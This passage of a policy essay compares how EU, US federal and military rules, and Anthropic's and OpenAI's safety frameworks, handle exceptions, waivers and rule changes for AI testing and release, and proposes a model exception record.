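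If developers later find reason to doubt the reference model, they have six months to find another or complete the steps they skipped. The code's drafters presumably wanted to avoid forcing several products off the market at once, but six months is a long time to keep a model in use after the main reason for testing it less no longer holds.

A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is better than excusing the developer outright, because the missing evidence counts against the release. But a developer could easily abuse the rule by offering evaluators so little money or access that nobody suitable applied.

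The code's other exception applies to the Model Report. A signatory normally has to give this report to the EU's AI Office before placing a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it must provide an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead.

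The developer still has to finish its risk assessment before release, so this exception doesn't allow it to postpone any tests. But the regulator may not see most of the supporting evidence until three weeks after it learns why the developer thinks a model is safe, and by then millions of people could be using the model.

### Waivers in US federal agencies

American civilian agencies work under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. It doesn't cover national security systems, and its rules on high-impact AI don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

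An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. It must also write an impact assessment, have someone uninvolved in development review it, and monitor the system afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a specific application. The officer must first make a written finding, based on a risk assessment of that system in its particular setting, that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

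The first ground is demanding because the officer has to compare the danger of using an untested system with the danger of waiting. The second ground doesn't require that comparison. For example, an officer could find that testing would halt work at a benefits office during a staff shortage, without showing that the untested system would make fewer mistakes than the overworked staff.

The officer must coordinate with other officials but can't delegate the decision to a subordinate, so it is clear who is responsible. But her job also includes promoting AI in the agency, which conflicts somewhat with deciding when the agency can skip a test. She doesn't need OMB's approval for a waiver, but must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days. She can revoke a waiver at any time, and must report that within 30 days too.

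She must also keep a central record of waivers, certify each year that every waiver is still valid, and reassess a waiver if the system's use changes significantly. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as the law allows. If it has no waivers, it must announce that instead.

A pilot is exempt from the minimum requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, keeps a record of it, and makes sure that it is limited in scale and duration. The agency must still follow the requirements where practicable and let people opt out where possible. OMB doesn't define "limited", so an agency could plausibly call a six-month trial in 20 offices a pilot.

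Individual agencies can write their own versions of the waiver. The National Archives allows one only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The Department of Homeland Security is much more permissive. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in its AI directive, even for uses that the directive prohibits. If the officer waives a test, later monitoring may still show that the system works badly. But a department usually prohibits a use because it considers the use wrong or too dangerous, and good test results wouldn't remove that objection.

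### How many agencies have used a waiver?

Waivers seem to be rare, though there is no clear public count. Most agencies don't mention them in their lists of AI uses, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. It describes the Department of Energy as "one of the only agencies with a waiver in use".

That waiver covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that finds lessons from past work in relevant documents. The department waived independent review, not testing before use. It also classified the tool as not high-impact, in which case the tool didn't need the waiver. The example therefore doesn't show that any agency has formally waived pre-deployment testing for a dangerous system.

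OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report on the waivers they have granted, so it should be possible to count them. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies disclosed roughly 3,600 AI uses for 2025. The number of waivers would be small by comparison. Most of those uses were still pilots or not yet in use, and many of the others weren't high-impact.

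Agencies have other ways to deal with an unmet requirement. They had to meet the requirements for high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what they did. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance records for 90 systems and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. Some agencies reclassified their systems, and a few appear to have missed the deadline. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

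A central office can make agencies' work easier by ruling in advance that a type of use is usually out of scope. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that an AI system can summarise applications for a hiring official if she independently reviews the underlying records and makes the decision herself. If she only approves the system's conclusions, the use is high-impact, and the agency must meet OMB's requirements or get a waiver.

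This distinction makes sense in principle but will be hard to check. An official with 300 applications and a summary of each might open every file for ten seconds and honestly believe she has reviewed them.

OMB lists some uses that it presumes are high-impact. An official who avoids a waiver by deciding that one of them isn't must document the decision for the chief AI officer, who can overrule it. The agency must still publish a summary of the decision, as it would for a waiver.

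### Waivers for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the January 2023 version, senior officials must review many of these weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior officials' review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver does not cover the legal review of whether the weapon is lawful.

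The waiver doesn't remove the directive's separate requirement for rigorous, realistic testing. But the senior officials who approve a weapon for use also check that it has had that testing. Without their check, the people running a weapons programme would have more freedom to decide that a short trial was realistic enough.

"Urgent military need" is a looser standard than either of OMB's grounds, because it depends on how much the military wants the weapon. A commander might urgently need a drone that can find targets while its radio is jammed, without knowing how often it would attack the wrong vehicle. The directive also sets no expiry date for the waiver. It is unclear whether the department changed this provision in 2026.

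### A triage tool in an epidemic

A hypothetical example shows how the European and American civilian procedures would work. During a serious epidemic, a hospital wants to use an AI tool that uses symptoms and vital signs to rank patients by how soon they need a doctor. The developer has nearly finished building the tool but has not finished evaluating it.

Suppose first that the hospital is in the EU and the year is 2029, so the postponed duties apply. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and software that assesses patients to guide their treatment is very probably a medical device too. Under the 2026 amendments, the provider of a high-risk system that falls into both categories follows the assessment procedure for the product. Under Article 46, only the exceptions in the product law then apply.

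The developer would therefore have to use Article 59 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which lets a national authority authorise a specific device before its assessment is complete if using it is in the interest of public health or patient safety. The EU brought this provision into effect early, in April 2020, to help with Covid-19. Article 59 is easier to satisfy than Article 46 because the authority doesn't have to conclude that the device already meets all the requirements. The Commission can extend a national authorisation to the whole EU for a limited time.

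Suppose the authorities decide that a different version, which only ranks emergency calls for ambulance dispatchers, isn't a medical device. Article 46 would then apply. The developer would explain why the epidemic justifies an exception and give the regulator evidence that the tool meets the Act's requirements. If the regulator agreed, the dispatchers could start using the tool that day, before the 15 days for objections had passed.

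However, the developer might have little reason to apply, because providers of this kind of system carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A developer with enough evidence to convince a regulator that its tool complies could probably finish its own assessment almost as quickly. Article 46 is more useful for systems that need an outside assessor, such as some biometric ones.

An ordinary hospital can't use the urgent route, but a civil protection authority running the ambulance service could use the tool first and request authorisation afterwards. If the regulator refused, the service would have to stop using the tool immediately and discard its rankings. The duty to discard results makes much more sense for police evidence than for ambulances, where it could hurt patients because doctors would need the rankings to find people the tool had wrongly placed at the end of the queue.

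Suppose the US Department of Veterans Affairs wants the original tool for its hospitals. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes "patient diagnosis, risk assessment, or treatment", according to Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says*. An official's argument that nurses will make the real decisions would be hard to believe in a crowded emergency department, where the tool's whole purpose is to save nurses time.

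The department could run a four-week pilot in one hospital if the chief AI officer certified it. It would have to let patients opt out where possible, but some would be too ill to choose. The department would need a waiver to use the tool everywhere before testing it.

To find that full testing would increase the overall risk, the chief AI officer would have to estimate how many deaths would result from a three-week delay. Suppose four patients a week are dying because they wait too long for care. A sound tool would reduce this to two, while a tool with a serious fault, such as overlooking elderly patients with mild fevers, would raise it to ten. Over the three weeks, there would be 12 deaths without the tool, six with a sound tool and 30 with a faulty one. The expected number of deaths is therefore the same with or without the tool if the chance of a fault is 25%. If the chance is 20%, immediate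 use would lead to 10.8 deaths on average, and the officer could honestly make the finding.

But she may not know whether the chance is 20% or 40%, and a quick test could help. Suppose two days of running the tool on last month's patient records would catch half of all serious faults, and the department would drop a tool that failed. If the chance of a fault is 20%, the expected number of deaths over the three weeks falls to about 9.3, which is lower than if she waited or started at once. OMB doesn't set a minimum length for pre-deployment testing, so the two-day test might meet the requirement without a waiver.

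If she granted a waiver, she would have to report it to OMB within 30 days, and the department would have to publish a summary. The end of the epidemic would surely count as a significant change, so she would then have to reassess the waiver. The argument that patients can't wait for tests would be much weaker by then. If nobody reassessed the waiver, it could last until the next yearly certification, well after the emergency.

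### Burdens, expiry and publicity

| Exception | Who decides | What they must find | When it ends | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46, normal route | National regulator | Exceptional public reasons, and the system meets the Act's requirements | After a limited period, while the assessment continues | Commission and other EU countries |
| Article 46, urgent route | Police or civil protection authority at first, then the regulator | Urgent security reasons or an imminent threat to life | Immediately, if the regulator refuses | The same, except for sensitive police data |
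| Code of practice, similar model | Developer | No sign of greater risk than the reference model | Within six months, if the reference model loses its status | AI Office |
| Code of practice, late report | Developer, if the AI Office accepts its good faith | Reasons for release, in an interim report | After 15 business days | AI Office |
| OMB waiver | Agency's chief AI officer | The requirement would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | No fixed date, but needs yearly certification | OMB and the public |
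| OMB pilot | Agency's chief AI officer | The pilot is limited in scale and duration | When the pilot ends | People taking part, where possible |
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | Deputy secretary of defense | Urgent military need | Not specified | Not specified |

Most of these rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to skip or postpone a requirement, but they differ in what that person has to prove. Article 46 requires evidence about the system itself. The weapons waiver and OMB's second ground require evidence of a need, which is much easier to produce in a crisis and does little to show whether the system will work. A developer's rule for urgent releases should require both kinds of evidence, because even an urgent need for a triage tool doesn't justify using one that performs worse than the nurses.

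Article 46 has the most useful approach to expiry because it requires the provider to continue the assessment and limits the exception to the time this takes. OMB's yearly certification is easier to administer, but an officer can renew a waiver every year without anyone ever running the test. The officer should have to give a date for the test when granting the waiver, or explain why no test will ever be practical.

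OMB has the strongest rule on publicity. Under Article 46, governments learn about an authorisation, but nobody has to tell the patients or job applicants whom the system ranks. With a published summary, a doctor who notices strange rankings could learn that the tool's testing is unfinished and might report them sooner.

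## Who checks exceptions afterwards, and when is the rule changed instead?

US federal agencies must record every waiver and certify each year that it is still valid. AI developers keep no equivalent public register, so later review depends mostly on what they choose to examine. In October 2024, a year after adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic checked whether it had followed the policy and reported four lapses.

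### Four lapses and a longer deadline

Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in its policy without updating the policy. It considered the new tasks a stronger test, and the policy was ambiguous about whether the change required an update.

In the third lapse, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, which help a model perform at its best. One of these, best-of-N, lets the model try a task several times and counts only the best attempt. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, so a test without this technique can understate a model's ability. Anthropic had recorded the gaps in an internal report and thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

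The fourth lapse concerned a safety buffer. The policy required tests that could show a model was still short of the danger level by a sixfold margin of scale. In one area of risk, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to show this. Its methods couldn't support a confident forecast, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe about the three-day lapse but harder to be sure of for the missing techniques, because what the company knew about its models came partly from the tests that lacked those techniques.

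The next version of the policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

This could be a good reason even for a company that wants to find dangers quickly. Suppose a dangerous ability can appear at any time. A rushed test every three months catches it half the time, and a careful test every six months catches it nine times in ten. With the rushed tests, the ability goes unnoticed for 4.5 months on average: 1.5 months until the first test, and another three because some tests miss it. With the careful tests, the average is about 3.7 months. Testing every three months finds the ability sooner only if the rushed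 tests catch it more than about 58% of the time.

The worry is that Anthropic missed a deadline by three days, judged its own lapse harmless and then extended the time allowed from three months to six. A one-off exception would have covered the delay and left the three-month rule in force. If a developer relaxes a rule whenever it fails to meet it, its compliance record can improve while it does less testing. But outsiders might never have learned of these lapses if Anthropic hadn't reported them, and a company that expects only criticism for such a review has little reason to publish another.

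### A narrower security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by more kinds of insider.

Anthropic gave two reasons that concern weapons. It thought the main danger at this level was that many people would get access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's refusals across many requests, than through theft. It also thought too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

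The second reason is weaker than it looks. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely, but a single thief could put the model online for anyone to use.

The timing also makes the change hard to assess. Neither reason seems to depend on anything Anthropic learned that month. If it had narrowed the standard in the version of the policy it published on 31 March, the change would have come more than seven weeks before the launch. Anthropic's explanation doesn't cover whether its security could have met the older wording, so outsiders can't tell whether it narrowed the standard because the wording was too broad or because it would otherwise have broken the rule.

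### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. Its main argument was that a careful developer can make the world less safe by pausing while others continue.

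Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

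Some of the safeguards for more capable models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

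According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old pledge had an escape clause from the first version of the policy. The clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

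Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but security against state attackers became a recommendation for the whole industry.

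Under the old version, Anthropic might soon have had to make a special safety argument for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 also removed that requirement and kept only a higher threshold for AI research. In return, Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it isn't bound to meet.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its rules, the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that the company thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Three months later, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement.

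Such a long gap can weaken the existing rules. Staff know that the company considers the rules outdated, so a manager who wants to skip a requirement can argue that it will soon be dropped. OpenAI could prevent this by confirming that the old framework applies in full until a new one takes effect.

### Can a company bind itself with a rule it can rewrite?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defends commitments that a company can revise. He argues that a rigid promise can force a developer to make large sacrifices that hardly reduce the risk. In his view, the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. It got many teams at Anthropic to work together on making models harder to jailbreak, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But he saw no way to meet the security goals for the next levels in time without something like a pause,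 possibly for years.

Karnofsky also thinks the old rule distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If the company has to stop work when its staff conclude that a model is dangerous, they have a strong reason to conclude that it is safe. Under version 3.0, they can report a high risk without triggering a pause. This may well make the reports more honest, but a report of high risk now has fewer consequences.

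Critics reply that a rule doesn't constrain a company that rewrites it when it starts to bind. The old policy seemed to specify when Anthropic would pause, but in practice a pause also depended on whether the company's leaders still agreed with the rule when the time came. The critics expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the consequence of not having the safeguards. Some say people chose their careers partly because of the pledge.

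Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, and Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for such policies. But the escape clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that its pledge was binding. Anthropic also made the change before it had declared that any model needed the higher safeguards, which counts somewhat in its favour because it wasn't rewriting the rule to release a model that had already failed. However, it expected its models to need them fairly soon, so the rule was close to taking effect.

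Williams and Freund, whose article the Centre for the Governance of AI published as their personal view, compare three options for Anthropic's pledge: keeping it and pausing, keeping it and using the escape clause, or dropping it openly. They prefer the third, partly because using the escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic still chooses its own goals and judges its own progress.

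Much of this dispute is about how costly it should be to change a rule. Suppose rewriting a safety rule would cost a developer $50 million in lost trust and departing staff. The developer would accept a delay that cost $20 million, but would rewrite the rule to avoid one that cost $500 million. A revisable rule can therefore prevent a lot of minor carelessness and still fail when the most money is at stake.

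Anthropic's board of directors must approve any change to the company's policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect but need not give earlier notice. A better rule would require 90 days' notice for any change that weakens a safeguard. Under that rule, the narrower ASL-3 standard would have taken effect on 12 August 2025, and Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the older standard in May, wait, or get an open exception. Karnofsky's concern about bad commitments would still matter, but Anthropic would have to keep a bad one for only three months.

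Some revisions have strengthened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it required itself to disclose when it removes information from a public Risk Report. But under the July version, Anthropic must share the complete report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

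The July version also clarified the threshold that can make outside review compulsory. Suppose AI tools would have doubled the pace of AI progress, but a chip shortage halved it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic wouldn't count this as the "dramatic acceleration" that crosses the threshold, although a model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost would still cross it. The company reasons that a steady pace may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway progress. But the AI tools would be equally powerful with or without the chip shortage.

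### Who can look at a decision afterwards?

Anthropic's employees can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose between several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. The RSO also interprets the policy, so an employee who wants to challenge one of the RSO's rulings might prefer to report to someone else. If the report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

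Anthropic must promptly investigate reports of possible breaches, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record. The board receives a summary of all such reports every quarter, and hears sooner about a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic may tell the public about such a breach, but it doesn't have to.

An employee can report a departure as a breach only if a rule still prohibits it. Someone who noticed in September 2024 that the evaluations were late could have reported it, but a month later the rules would have allowed the same three-month gap. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations, which should help when an employee isn't sure whether a rule covers the case.

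About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside organisation to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers aren't asked to judge whether the company's safety decisions were good. They could report that a Risk Report was two weeks late, for example, but not that its biology test was too easy. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the results.

When Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between two Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. This comes close to a proper review of past decisions, although the people who made the decision may also approve the report.

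The Long-Term Benefit Trust receives each Risk Report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, along with employees' criticisms of the draft. The Trust can then ask for an outside review of all or part of the report. It has no general power under the policy to reverse a release, and its approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers impose.

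Outside reviewers get the Risk Report with almost nothing removed. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model above the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Otherwise, Anthropic or the Trust decides whether to have a review.

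The review also happens late. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days of receipt. They could therefore publish their objections more than a month after the company made its decision. Anthropic wants to move the review ahead of the board's in future. That would make it much more useful, because the company could change its plans more easily before a product is released than withdraw the product afterwards.

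OpenAI's board has more formal power, because it can reverse the company leadership's decisions. But its Safety and Security Committee has no fixed time for reviewing a release, so the board might not learn of a mistake until the model has millions of users.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations that now have staff inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI has set up a secure on-site environment for them and procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The assessors may notice a problem much earlier than a reader of a system card would. But under OpenAI's framework, its leadership still decides what to release, so the assessors have to rely on persuasion and on what they can publish.

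### What do the new laws add?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) gives outsiders a legal basis for checking whether large developers keep their promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model.

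California officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't require state approval for a release or give officials the power to cancel an exception.

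Once a framework is legally binding, a developer that expects to break a strict promise has a reason to delete it first or replace it with a vaguer one that is harder to break. Ambiguous wording already makes violations difficult to establish, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. The duty to justify changes should discourage such changes a little, but a company can publish a poor justification and still comply.

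The law may also not cover changes to a developer's best-known promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written documents, separate from their voluntary policies, to meet their legal duties. If California treats only those documents as the binding frameworks, either company could weaken its voluntary policy without having to justify the change under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require large developers to publish their safety plans, and they will have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

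Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could make it harder for a company to hide an exception, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

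In the table, "not checked" marks points that the comparison doesn't cover, including all the terms of Illinois's SB 315.

| Check | What it can see | When | Can it reverse a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by Anthropic's staff | Possible breaches that employees notice | At any time | No, but Anthropic must correct a confirmed breach |
| Anthropic's procedural review | Whether it followed its main procedures | About once a year | No |
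| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports, internal criticism and regular briefings | Usually after executives approve a report | No general power; can refuse approval in one kind of case |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Nearly complete Risk Reports | Comments due 30 days after receipt | No |
| OpenAI's board | Leadership's decisions and the reports it requests | No fixed time | Yes |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring, within an agreed scope | During the current pilot | No |
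| California's SB 53 | Frameworks, model reports, risk summaries and incidents | At release, about quarterly, and after incidents | No, but the state can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incidents | From January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| White House accord | Internal controls, through an auditor | Not checked | No power that a court would enforce |

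### What would a good exception record contain?

All these reviewers' work would be easier if developers kept a short record of each exception. The invented example below returns to the small developer whose rules require 14 days of red-teaming, and whose red team fell ill after eight. A product manager asks to release the model to 500 vetted customers before the team finishes.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
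|---|---|
| Requirement | Fourteen days of outside red-teaming before release; the team has completed eight |
| Reason | Four of the five testers are ill, and qualified replacements would take three weeks to find |
| Risk | Nobody has tested very long conversations; staff see a 3% chance that the last six days would reveal a fault serious enough to stop the release |
| Compensating measure | Only 500 vetted customers get access, conversations have a length limit, and staff review a sample every day |
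| Approver | The head of safety, on 3 March; the product manager can't approve her own request |
| Expiry | Access ends automatically at noon on 24 March unless the model has passed the remaining tests |
| Disclosure | Customers know before they sign up, the board hears within a day, and the public report on the model includes the exception |
| Later review | By 7 April, someone who wasn't involved compares the test results with the 3% estimate |

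The length limit directly addresses what the red team hasn't tested. A promise to "monitor the model closely" would be much less useful, since staff might not recognise a fault that nobody has described. The expiry also gives the people who want the release a reason to finish the tests on time, because they lose their customers if they don't.

The next table compares these fields with what the two companies' rules commit them to publish. Anthropic's entries cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in a Risk Report. OpenAI's entries cover lowering its safeguards because of a rival, the only case in which it promises a public statement.

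| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Yes, the safeguard it departed from | Yes, that it is lowering its safeguards |
| Reason | Not specifically | Partly, since only a rival's conduct can justify the change |
| Risk | Yes, the effect on overall risk | Partly, through a comparison with the rival's safeguards |
| Compensating measure | Not specifically | Partly, through the same comparison |
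| Approver | No | No |
| Expiry | No | No |
| Disclosure | Usually in the next Risk Report | Yes, but with no deadline |
| Later review | Partly, in the next Risk Report | No specific commitment |

Companies sometimes publish more than they have promised. In its 2024 review, Anthropic named the requirements it had missed, explained why, and gave its view of the risk. It didn't name anyone who had approved the late evaluations in advance, and possibly nobody had.

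A developer could publish most of these fields safely. Until the exception expires, it might have to withhold the exact weakness it hasn't tested, because an attacker could use this information. But it could publish the approver's job title and the expiry date immediately.

The records would also help a developer decide when to change a rule. If the red team needs more than 14 days for every model, the developer should revise the schedule. If the developer keeps asking for exceptions because its launch dates are too early, it should change the dates instead. NASA granted six launch waivers in a row before Challenger's last flight, and a reviewer who saw them side by side could have asked why the same problem kept coming back.

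The developer should also be careful about dropping a test because it hasn't found anything lately. Suppose it grants ten exceptions, finishes the tests each time, and finds no serious faults in the last six days of each test period. Even if the ten models are a fair sample, the true share of models with such faults could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the developer does decide to shorten the red-teaming, it should apply the new rule from the next model onwards, so that the manager waiting to launch the current one gains nothing from the change.
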